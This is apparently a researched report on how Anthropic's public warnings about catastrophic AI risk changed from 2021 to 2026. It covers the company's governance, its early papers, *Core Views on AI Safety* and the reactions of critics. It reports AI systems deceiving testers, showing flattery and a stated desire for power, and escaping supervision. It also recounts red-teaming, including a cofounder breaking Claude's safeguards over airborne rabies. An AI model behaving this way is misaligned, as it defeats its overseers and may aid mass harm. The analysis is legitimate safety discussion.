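# How Anthropic's public statements on catastrophic AI risk changed, 2021–2026

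## Anthropic, its spokespeople and the kinds of record they leave

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, based in San Francisco, that develops and sells access to the Claude family of AI models. It also researches AI safety, and its leaders have publicly warned that the technology they are building could lead to catastrophe: mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or the collapse of a society's institutions. Those warnings have changed a good deal over five years. In 2021 and 2022 the company published little on the subject. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026).

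### The company

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Accounts differ slightly on when and why they left. Glover (2024), in *Anthropic*, dates the departure to 2020 and attributes it to the group's worries about OpenAI's commitment to safety. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) gives much the same reason. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic* dates the departure to 2019 and attributes it to OpenAI's ventures with Microsoft. The 2019 date is probably a mistake, since the overview on the same page describes the group planning its new organisation in late 2020. The Microsoft explanation is harder to dismiss, and it is compatible with the safety explanation, though less flattering.

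Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and had around 40 staff by April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). It released Claude in March 2023. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest on record. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. That commitment matters for any talk of slowing down.

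Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose alongside the interests of its stockholders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design and published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives that purpose as to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post Anthropic published in September 2023, explains that Delaware law permits the directors of such a company to weigh its public purpose against profit. Glover describes this balancing as a legal duty. In either case, only the stockholders can enforce it. The public can neither vote on the directors nor sue them, and Anthropic conceded that the corporate form does not align directors' incentives with the public interest.

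To make up for this, the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, which now elects four of the seven directors. It is uncertain how much the Trust could do in a real conflict. Anthropic disclosed in the same post that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, objected that the company had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Since the stock market listing, the seven co-founders have also held 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

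### Who speaks for it

Five of those co-founders do most of the company's public speaking. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, led safety teams at OpenAI. His sister Daniela Amodei is president. Jack Clark, a former journalist, has led the company's policy work and writes a newsletter about AI research. Jared Kaplan, a physicist, is chief science officer, and Chris Olah leads research on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

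Their votes give their personal opinions more weight than those of ordinary executives, who may hold views that their company never acts on. Of the five, Amodei wrote nearly all of the long texts, so a change in "Anthropic's" message is quite often a change in what he chose to write about. His long public essays begin only in October 2024, so there is far more of his prose from later years on every subject, including the benefits of AI. A simple count of alarming sentences per year would therefore be misleading.

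### Four categories of risk

The categories come from Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, 2026). Amodei starts from what he calls powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run as millions of fast, autonomous copies. He asks the reader to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing as a new country around 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should fear from them. Each category corresponds to a different assumption about that country.

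- Loss of control: the country has aims of its own and pursues them against human interests, in ways people cannot stop. Amodei's label is "autonomy risks".
- Misuse for destruction: the country obeys whoever hires it, and terrorists or a lone attacker hire part of it to cause mass harm, above all with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
- Power seizure: a government, a company or a small group controls the country and uses it to gain or entrench power that nobody can hold to account.
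- Economic disruption: the country is peaceful, but so productive that it throws large numbers of people out of work or concentrates wealth to an extreme degree.

Amodei's fifth category, "indirect effects", covers whatever sudden, rapid scientific progress might disrupt. He calls it a catchall for unknown unknowns, which makes it too broad to trace through five years of documents.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or shows behaviour its developers did not intend. It is a possible cause of loss of control but is distinct from it. A model that deceives its testers in a laboratory is misaligned, but its developers can still switch it off. The line between destruction and power seizure depends on who acts and why. A gang that uses AI to wreck hospital computers is engaged in destruction, while a state that uses the same skills to dominate its neighbours is seizing power. Amodei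 distinguishes the two by the strength they require. If defence is hard, destruction takes little power, so the threat comes from the many small actors, whereas seizing power requires enough strength to overcome everyone else.

These are the terms of 2026, and applying them to a text from 2021 makes it seem to say less than it did. In its first funding announcement, Anthropic (2021) wrote of making AI systems "steerable" without describing what an unsteerable one might do. A search for "loss of control" finds nothing there, but the same worry may well have been behind the word "steerable", and the absence of a risk from a public text is poor evidence of what the founders privately believed. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and read a whole theory of catastrophe into one adjective. A reasonable rule is to credit an early text with a risk if it describes the harm, in whatever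 words, and otherwise to record only that the wording is compatible with the concern.

### Judging prominence

Prominence means how much weight a statement gives to a risk. The indicators are where the risk appears in the statement, how much of the text it takes up, and what remedy the author proposes for it. The remedy is usually the most informative, because it is easier to call a danger grave than to propose that somebody pay to prevent it.

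Amodei's discussion of misuse for destruction illustrates this measure, because biological weapons are much more prominent in it than cyberattacks. Biological weapons come first and fill most of that part of the essay. The remedies he discusses include filters that block dangerous answers, which account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, and he suggests that the time for a targeted law may be near. Cyberattacks get one paragraph towards the end and a general assurance that Anthropic is working to stop them. Yet AI-led cyberattacks had already happened on a large scale when he wrote, while AI-assisted biological attacks had not. He gives cyberattacks less space because they kill far fewer people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. Those reasons concern severity rather than likelihood, so the most prominent risk in a text isn't necessarily the one its author thinks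 most probable.

The order in which a text discusses risks can also be misleading on its own. The essay discusses destruction before power seizure, but Amodei writes that people should worry "likely substantially more" about power seizure.

### What each kind of record can show

Several people have presumably had to approve the wording of a post on Anthropic's website, so it is good evidence of the company's official position but is unlikely to reveal any internal disagreement.

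Testimony is addressed to lawmakers, who choose the subject of a hearing and look for something they can legislate on. A witness therefore has good reason to lead with dangers that an existing government agency or statute already covers. If a witness doesn't mention a risk, that may reflect the committee's priorities more than the witness's own.

Essays on Amodei's personal site are the best guide to his considered view, since he chooses the topic, length and order. They are not entirely private documents, though, and he thanks "very many of the staff at Anthropic" for comments on drafts of the January 2026 essay. In that essay he gives his forecasts and fears mostly in the first person, but on transparency legislation (laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests) he writes of "Anthropic's view", and sentences written that way count as company policy.

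Because interviews are unscripted, they record opinions, and sometimes numbers, that editing would remove, but headlines tend to omit the qualifications. In 2025, for example, Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He has complained that some people missed the time range and thought he meant the losses were already under way.

Safety policies and positions on legislation are stronger evidence, because they can hurt the company's business. The filters against biological weapons cut into its margins. Financial Express, citing the prospectus, reports that the US administration moved to restrict Anthropic's government business after the company opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But Amodei writes that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it advocated policies at odds with the government's,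 so disagreeing with the government did not obviously hurt it with investors.

The stock market listing added a prospectus, a legal document for people deciding whether to buy shares, which Anthropic (2026) filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) quotes its warning of "catastrophic existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and that the company was trying to sound as normal as possible. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had published an essay urging the industry to slow down. The company's beliefs probably didn't change much in those six weeks, but the prospectus had a different audience, and a careless sentence in it would have had different legal consequences.

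### Motives

Anthropic says that people worried about safety founded it and that it has kept to the same cautious line ever since. Amodei writes in a footnote that the company argued for a judicious, evidence-based approach when AI risk was a popular subject and continued to do so when it became unpopular. On the day of the listing, he promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, adding, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Hindustan Times reported the statement in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The claim of consistency can be checked against dated documents, but it is too early to check the promise.

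Some sceptics suspect that the warnings are a form of advertising, and Quartz remarked that Amodei had delivered his January 2026 essay "from a podium built out of venture capital". Others suspect that the company tones its warnings down when money is at stake. The prospectus fits the second suspicion better, since a company that used warnings as advertising would be unlikely to tone them down for its largest audience of investors yet. But lawyers heavily shape a prospectus, so it is weak evidence for either suspicion.

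In its post on the Trust, Anthropic wrote that public benefit and commercial success are usually not at odds and are often "strongly synergistic". If so, readers cannot tell from most of its safety statements whether the company was motivated by conviction or self-interest, because either could have led it to say the same thing. The useful cases are those where the two conflict because a warning or policy loses the company a customer, a political ally or time.

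### The main documents

The exact dates for 2022 and for March and November 2023 come from Timelines Wiki, and the month of the 2024 essay comes from madplay's blog post *Dario Amodei’s 《The Adolescence of Technology》*.

| Date | Document | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2021 | Announcement of a $124 million funding round | Company post |
| 29 April 2022 | Announcement of a $580 million funding round | Company post |
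| 8 March 2023 | *Core Views on AI Safety* | Company post |
| July 2023 | Amodei's evidence to a US Senate subcommittee | Testimony |
| September 2023 | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first version | Safety policy |
| 1 November 2023 | Amodei's remarks at the AI Safety Summit in Britain | Statement to governments |
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Essay by Amodei |
| April 2025 | *The Urgency of Interpretability* | Essay by Amodei |
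| May 2025 | Amodei's interview with Axios on job losses | Interview |
| 26 January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Essay by Amodei |
| 12 September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Essay by Amodei |
| 26 October 2026 | Prospectus for the stock market listing (Form S-1) | Legal filing |
| 19 November 2026 | Amodei's message on the first day of trading | Company statement |

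## Funding announcements and research papers, 2021–2022: a low public profile

Before March 2023, the public had little evidence of what Anthropic feared beyond two funding announcements, some research papers and a few interviews. Neither announcement names a catastrophe. Some of the papers allude to grave danger, usually in a sentence or two before the technical work. Dario Amodei made the plainest statement in a long podcast interview in March 2022, when he spoke of a possible threat to humanity and then questioned the value of talking about it much.

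### The two announcements

When Anthropic announced its first $124 million in funding on 28 May 2021, it promised to develop large-scale AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust", meaning that people could direct them, understand why they act as they do, and rely on them in unfamiliar conditions. The announcement uses the word "safety" three times and "risk" once, in the name of an investor, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Amodei's statement put capability first, describing the goal as research that would let the company build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them for people's benefit.

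In April 2022, Anthropic announced a second round, of $580 million, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. This announcement is a little more specific than the first. In it, Amodei said Anthropic would examine "the unpredictable ways in which capabilities and safety issues can emerge at-scale". The company also wanted tools for looking inside large models so that it could be confident "that the safeguards actually work", which comes close to admitting that they might not. But Anthropic didn't describe what would happen if they failed, and the word "risk" again appears only in the name of the same investor.

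Neither funding announcement counts as a statement about catastrophic risk if a text must describe the harm to qualify. This isn't very surprising, since companies seldom discuss disasters when they announce funding.

The announcement left journalists to guess at the motive. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* noted how little detail there was about the company's plans and suggested that bias was the likely concern. Its example was GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that several of Anthropic's founders had helped to build. GPT-3 produced violent language more than 60% of the time when given the start of a sentence that mentioned Muslims. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) treated the story as a split within OpenAI, which had moved from non-profit research towards revenue and a close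 dependence on Microsoft. Neither outlet mentioned catastrophe, and the announcement gave them no particular reason to.

### What the researchers told other researchers

Askell, Bai and colleagues were much blunter in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They began by observing that current AI models can be hard to understand, predict and control. They added in the next sentence that these problems "might produce truly devastating results" if future systems became more powerful and more widely used, and interacted with the world in ways nobody could yet foresee. They indicated the scale of the harm and its general cause, a failure of control, but not the form it would take.

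The paper had modest aims. It defined an "aligned" AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, and tested simple ways to move models closer to that. One was to show a model 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant before it answered anything. This improved scores on the paper's alignment tests and barely reduced the larger models' abilities.

Anthropic's researchers also acknowledged that some of the most worried researchers expected extremely capable AI to pose a different kind of problem from current systems. "We share this concern," they wrote, though they thought it sensible to start with existing models. If alignment research kept failing, they argued, that would be a persuasive reason to put more resources into it and to adopt "more cautious norms around scaling up and deploying models". By December 2021 they had therefore made a conditional case for caution in building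 larger models, at the end of a bullet point in a technical introduction, but they were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

Two months later, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave policymakers a reason to expect trouble. It relies on scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's average error at predicting text to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. The average error falls so smoothly that a developer can estimate how far a larger budget will lower it. But individual abilities can appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80% right. The predictable improvement gives developers good financial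 reasons to build the next model before anyone knows what it will be able to do.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (2022) warned of "novel risks of harmful behavior" that are hard to predict and may grow more severe as models become more capable. Its examples were much milder than the argument allows. In one, players of a fantasy game built on GPT-3 manipulated it into discussing any subject they liked. In another, the researchers showed how a harmful ability can appear unnoticed by having language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task they thought no language model should be given. They conceded that the sudden jumps they had documented were in fairly harmless skills. The same reasoning would apply to a sudden ability to design pathogens or deceive people, though the introduction does not say so.

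Later papers from 2022 have a narrower focus. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) describes a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained to give the kind they prefer. According to the abstract, this "alignment training" improves results on almost all the language tests the researchers ran and doesn't interfere with skills such as programming. The abstract doesn't cite any danger as the motive for the work.

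Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues opened *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) by listing harms that others had already found in language models: social bias, offensive text, leaked personal information, extremist writing, falsehoods, and help with disinformation campaigns. Their only comment on the future was that "the scope of possible harms seems likely to grow". They recruited 324 crowdworkers to red-team models of several sizes, which means attacking them on purpose to find their faults, and published 38,961 of the attacks. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other types showed no such trend.

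Their method affected which dangers they could find. The researchers let the crowdworkers decide what counted as "harmful", without knowing what expertise those workers had. This works well for finding insults and advice on petty crime, but poorly for finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because few crowdworkers would know what to ask or whether the answer was right. In March 2022, Daniela Amodei said that Anthropic's own scientists would ask a model how to take over the world, as if in a board game, to see whether it would produce "some grand master plan", while hired contractors asked it which poison to use on a neighbour's dog.

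In December, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) published *Constitutional AI*. They wanted AI systems to stay well behaved once some of their abilities "reach or exceed human-level performance", and inferred that people would not be able to supervise everything such systems did. They therefore had AI do part of the supervising. Researchers gave a model around ten written principles, prompted it to criticise and revise its own harmful answers using them, and trained it on the revisions. In a second stage, a model used the principles to judge which of two answers was better, and those judgements replaced human ratings of harm.

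Bai and colleagues wrote that AI supervision can work only if the supervisor's abilities keep pace with those of the system it oversees and the supervisor stays aligned with human intentions. They also warned that automating supervision might obscure how decisions get made. People might lose control of AI if a supervisor met neither condition, but the paper's introduction doesn't draw that conclusion, and its worked example is about breaking into a neighbour's wifi.

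The papers were therefore franker than the bland announcements, but the difference is easy to exaggerate because the papers were public and their warnings were short. The warnings also did not grow stronger over time, since the strongest wording is in the first of these five papers, from 2021.

### The podcast interview of March 2022

In the 2022 interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Lucas Perry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds and supports work on AI safety, asked whether "existential safety" had a place in Anthropic's work. Dario Amodei said it was part of the motivation. He argued that as AI systems become more capable than people and start acting with a good deal of independence, they might do "something really scary that we can't stop" if their developers haven't made that independence serve human wishes. This, he said, could become "some kind of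 threat to humanity".

Here the chief executive himself described loss of control as a harm. He endorsed the concern cautiously, calling it "an argument with many steps" that seemed at least potentially legitimate to Anthropic's founders, with stakes high enough to justify thinking about it. But he found the problem hard to work on directly and was "not even sure how much value there is" in discussing it much at that stage. He preferred to study existing models that shared some of the worrying properties, being open-ended, unpredictable and in narrow ways more capable than people.

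The interview also covered other risks, with less emphasis. Perry asked about the enormous profits that powerful AI might bring, and Dario Amodei replied that distributing them was too large a problem for one company. He listed "concentration of power" among the harms that people already had serious reason to worry about and that would get worse without intervention. Asked whether a system could be made to improve itself, he said that AI might one day build better versions of itself but could not do so yet. Daniela Amodei, who had felt the checks on a financial business every day at the payments company Stripe, was amazed that AI remained largely unregulated. Her brother was warier of early legislation. He suggested that laws work best when they formalise proven practices, because legislators writing about a technology that doesn't exist yet may not even know which categories to use.

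He also thought blind pessimism and blind optimism were the two least useful attitudes in the debate, because one was meant to create fear and the other complacency. This somewhat supports Anthropic's later claim that it has always argued for a measured approach, though one interview can't show that it did so consistently.

Perry raised the argument in the interview, and Amodei said that most listeners probably knew it already. Eight weeks later, in the announcement of the $580 million, Amodei spoke only of "safety issues". He was evidently concerned about loss of control, but the press release left this out. This one case doesn't explain every other omission, however, and these early texts offer little evidence of what he thought about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

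### Why so quiet?

Anthropic later explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that its motto had been "show, don't tell" and that it had concentrated on releasing safety research. The motto seems to reflect the company's approach at the time, since Amodei told the Future of Life Institute in 2022 that Anthropic was "relatively low key" and wanted its research to speak for itself. It also helps explain why the papers cover behavior that researchers could demonstrate, such as toxic answers and sudden jumps in arithmetic, rather than catastrophes that hadn't happened. It explains less about the funding announcements, which were public statements rather than research and could have included a sentence about why safety mattered.

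Anthropic also kept a low profile because it was reluctant to speed up the field. It generally did not publish research on making models more capable, and it tried to be careful even about demonstrating what its models could do. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The $580 million announcement that spring doesn't mention the model. Anthropic deployed Claude publicly only after the gap between it and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. By waiting, it probably gave up a head start with customers, which makes the decision better evidence of conviction than any statement from those years. However, this account comes from Anthropic itself, which gave it only after it had begun to deploy Claude.

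This reason mainly explains the silence about capabilities. It may also have discouraged warnings, since it is hard to tell the public that AI could soon be dangerous without advertising how powerful it is becoming. Amodei had said in the 2022 interview that Anthropic shouldn't be stirring up "excitement or hype" about giant models.

Amodei's temperament may also explain why there were so few interviews. In August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked him on the Dwarkesh Podcast why he was less public than the heads of other AI companies. Amodei answered that he was proud of it, and that being thought "boring and low profile" was roughly what he wanted. He said he had seen people tie themselves to a crowd's approval and lose the ability to change their minds, such as sceptics of deep learning who had made scepticism their public identity. He also wanted people to judge a company as an institution with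 incentives, because "friendly faces can be misleading". These reasons concern his own fame and have much less to do with the wording of a company's press releases.

The best explanation is probably his passing remark in 2022 that he doubted the value of much talk about catastrophe at that point. The remark dates from this period and addresses the subject directly. Practical limits must also have mattered. The company then had about 35 employees, with the equivalent of one and a half working on policy, and had yet to post links to several of its papers on its website. Its backers in both funding rounds included an organisation with "emerging risk" in its name, so a less flattering explanation, that talk of catastrophe would have frightened investors, fits poorly, though it may have been true of some.

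Some people who shared Anthropic's worries found its low profile frustrating. In an online discussion before March 2023, one participant asked which threats the company feared most and least, what evidence would reduce its confidence in experiments, and what it would do if it were the first to build human-level AI. The participant praised the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for engaging with such questions, and OpenAI for publishing its alignment plan, and was surprised that Anthropic had publicly engaged the least of the three. This was one person's impression, and the participant acknowledged that answering might have downsides. But readers could not have answered any of the questions from the two funding announcements.

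## The company's first full statement of its views, March 2023

On 8 March 2023, Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety*, its first long explanation of why it thought AI could go badly wrong. The company wrote that AI might match people at most intellectual tasks within about a decade, that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave reliably, and that the results could be catastrophic. It said it was publishing its views then because more people had become aware of AI progress; ChatGPT had come out a little over three months earlier. Dario Amodei had raised the possibility of losing control of AI in a podcast interview a year before, and that concern was now part of the company's official position.

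### The forecast

The forecast rests on scaling laws, which several of Anthropic's founders worked out in 2019 at OpenAI. They are power laws, so each tenfold increase in training computation cuts a model's error by roughly the same proportion, provided the model and its training data grow to match. Anthropic wrote that the computation used to train the largest models had at one stage been growing tenfold a year. In 2019 its founders thought that logical reasoning, or handling images as well as text, might be a "wall" that stopped progress, but by 2023 they thought AI had overcome both obstacles.

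Scaling laws don't predict particular abilities, so Anthropic judged those from past models, in a footnote to the copy of the post it put on the Effective Altruism Forum. GPT-3 had used about 250 times as much training computation as its predecessor, GPT-2, and Anthropic guessed that the best models of 2023 had used another 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected a further 1,000-fold increase over the next five years, which is roughly fourfold a year and well below the earlier tenfold pace. Many staff felt that a jump of this size could bring human-level performance on most tasks.

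Anthropic began its post by comparing AI to the industrial revolution. In the main text, it wrote that its whole picture of rapid progress was more likely right than wrong, although its own work might have biased it. In a footnote, it made the more cautious claim that the public facts supported a more than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. The two statements are compatible because 10% is a minimum, but someone who read only the footnote would be much less alarmed.

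Anthropic also described the start of recursive self-improvement, though it didn't use the term. It thought using AI in AI research could make the transition "especially swift", and it already saw signs of this in models that helped its researchers write code. It said it might prefer a transition spread over centuries, but it had to prepare for the one it expected. In 2023 the company treated the speed of AI progress as something to predict, but by September 2026 its chief executive was asking the industry to change it.

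### Misalignment and disruption

Anthropic explained the danger of misalignment with an analogy from chess, in which a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves. People supervising a system much more competent than human experts would be in the novice's position, and if the system's goals conflicted with their interests, "the consequences could be dire". Researchers had already seen milder faults in existing models, including dishonesty, flattery and a stated desire for power. Anthropic expected some problems to appear only once systems understood their own situation well enough to deceive people, so fixing the faults of 2023 would be weak evidence that developers could fix later ones.

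Anthropic's other worry was that rapid AI progress would disrupt employment, the wider economy and "power structures both within and between nations". It thought these disruptions could be catastrophic in themselves and could also make misalignment more likely, because companies or countries racing each other might deploy systems they had no good reason to trust. It didn't estimate how many people might lose their jobs or explain how a government or company might use AI to entrench itself.

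Misalignment is clearly more prominent than disruption. It comes first, takes up most of the text and is the focus of nearly all the remedies. Of the six research programmes Anthropic described, five concern whether a model does what its developers intend and how they could tell. The sixth, on effects on society, takes up two paragraphs. Anthropic added that if alignment turned out to be easy, it might put more effort into helping policymakers with "structural risks", which would then be among the largest remaining. So it ranked disruption lower partly because it was unsure how hard alignment would be.

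The post barely mentions the deliberate use of AI for mass harm. The phrase "intentional misuse" appears once, next to toxicity, in a list of present-day problems that would persist even if alignment were easy. The post does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or authoritarian states. By the measure used here, it contains a developed warning about loss of control, an undeveloped one about economic disruption, a hint about the seizure of power, and almost nothing about destruction.

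At least one person at Anthropic, cofounder Jack Clark, was thinking about biological weapons. He used a biological example to alarm US lawmakers at about the time the company left biology out of its fullest public account of the dangers. Clark described the episode after a reader of Anthropic's thread on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk, asked why the post left out the company's policy work. He replied through a colleague that the post was already long and he couldn't find an elegant way to fit policy in. He also mentioned showing Claude to the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of lawmakers. As he remembered it, he wanted to show how loose the model's safeguards were, so he had broken them to get it to play along when he asked how to make rabies airborne.

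### Three scenarios

Anthropic declined to predict how hard alignment would be. It described three scenarios and a different role for itself in each. It also mentioned a "near-pessimistic" variant without defining it.

| Scenario | How hard safety turns out to be | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods, such as training on human ratings, are largely sufficient | Help to bring about the benefits sooner, and perhaps turn towards advising policymakers |
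| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Near-pessimistic | Not defined | Possibly direct collective effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime |
| Pessimistic | People cannot control, or give values to, a system broadly more capable than themselves | Gather evidence that safety methods cannot work, and "sound the alarm" so that institutions prevent such systems |

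The best and worst cases may look the same until it is too late. A model that passes every test could be safe, or it could be deceiving its testers. Anthropic thought that telling these apart would be almost impossible with other methods but "merely very difficult" with interpretability. This was its main reason for what it called a "big, risky bet" on interpretability research. Evan Hubinger, an alignment team lead at the company, later took a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

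Because of this difficulty, Anthropic called for always acting as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until there was enough evidence against it. That is a demanding rule, and the post is vague about how to apply it. The company named the failure of its own safety techniques as a key sign of a pessimistic scenario, but did not specify how much failure would be enough or who would decide.

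In a reply on Anthropic's LessWrong thread, Olah would not give an official figure for how likely each scenario was. He said his colleagues' views averaged out to something like "a uniform prior over possibilities", meaning roughly equal weight on every level of difficulty, because there was so little evidence either way. He also called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying" and wrote that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against it. This language was stronger than any in the post itself and appeared only in the comments.

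Olah also acknowledged that Anthropic's research then focused more on the easier scenarios, where extra work seemed most likely to improve the odds. The first goal for the pessimistic scenarios was just to recognise them.

### Why a worried company would build the models

The scenarios don't explain why Anthropic had to train some of the most capable models in existence (frontier models) rather than study other people's. Anthropic gave four reasons:

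- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods hold up as models grow.
- If large models prove very dangerous, convincing the world will take evidence from large models.

Anthropic added in a footnote that buying access to another company's model would not be enough, because research on a model's internal workings and training requires developing the model in-house.

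Anthropic admitted that it faced a difficult trade-off. Safety research could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, but excessive caution could leave the most careful researchers studying models that were no longer relevant. The company said it would train traits such as deception into small models to study those traits, but not into models capable of serious harm. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if they met safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models. Six months later that plan became the Responsible Scaling Policy.

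The fourth reason is the weakest, since it can justify building almost anything. If a company must build a dangerous model to prove that such models are dangerous, the danger already exists by the time it has the proof. The limits meant to address this were still only planned in March 2023.

### What critics made of it

In notes last updated on 7 April 2023, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak called the post "awfully unpersuasive" on AI risk. His main complaint was that Anthropic had not discussed incentives. He expected its founders, funders and employees all to face enormous pressure to go faster, and thought a company that claimed it would resist needed to explain how. He found nothing on how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories or why those laboratories would pay attention to its safety research. He also objected that the post's account of two dangers left out "bad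 people doing bad things", which worried him much more at the time than alignment failures.

Matuschak is nearly right about misuse, since the post has only two words on it. On incentives, Anthropic conceded that its work might bias its forecasts, and it listed governance, hiring and partnerships among the things its safety concerns influenced. But it did not explain why it would put those concerns ahead of revenue when the two conflicted.

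Anthropic warned about competitive races between laboratories, generally didn't publish research that made models more capable, and had held back the first Claude. Several people on Anthropic's LessWrong thread praised this restraint and blamed OpenAI for the excitement that followed ChatGPT. Others doubted that the restraint had achieved much. One commenter guessed, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Another recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front in capabilities, to keep its research relevant, but not to lead. Anthropic's post contains no such promise. It also doesn't say whether the company would slow down too if OpenAI and DeepMind did, which a reader asked Anthropic on the Effective Altruism Forum.

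A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's post criticized the idea of preparing for every scenario at once. The commenter argued that training ever larger models is reasonable if alignment is easy but reckless if it is nearly impossible, so a company can't hedge by doing it anyway. The commenter suspected that giving every possibility equal weight had left Anthropic free to conclude that scaling was good whatever anyone argued. If Anthropic really expected larger models to surprise it, the commenter thought, it should stop scaling until it had worked out why abilities had changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A later post, *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, similarly argued that even a 15% chance that alignment would need a pause of 10 to 30 years made it "pretty crazy" to be racing as Anthropic was.

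This seems to be the best of the objections, because it uses the company's own premises. Anthropic could reply that it would stop at its planned safety thresholds, but whether that reply works depends on how strict the thresholds are, which nobody outside the company could judge yet. It could also reply that stopping alone would leave frontier development to less careful companies, although it made that argument only indirectly, by insisting that safety-minded researchers must not fall far behind.

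Matuschak quoted Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, on whether Anthropic's leaders could be trusted. Habryka thought the plan came down to having good people present when AI became dangerous. He said he could judge the character of Anthropic's leaders only slightly better than that of the leaders of FTX, an exchange that had gone bankrupt after its founder led Anthropic's 2022 funding round. Without trust in Anthropic's leaders, he thought, the company was merely "adding another player to an AI arms race".

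### The pause letter and the extinction statement

About two weeks after the post, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the request did not cover systems already on the market or AI research as a whole, so it was narrower than much of the coverage implied.

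Anthropic neither backed nor rejected the letter. A spokesperson told Kahn that it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to safety, and pointed him to an earlier company blog post on the subject. This response is consistent with *Core Views*, which said that current systems posed no imminent concern and treated a halt as a response to bad news about alignment. It is harder to reconcile with the rule about assuming the worst until there is evidence against it. Amodei and several other cofounders did not sign a public statement about slowing down until July 2026, when they asked for government help in building the tools to do so if it became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

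On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released its *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), a single sentence declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 people had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its signatories include at least six of Anthropic's seven cofounders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown.

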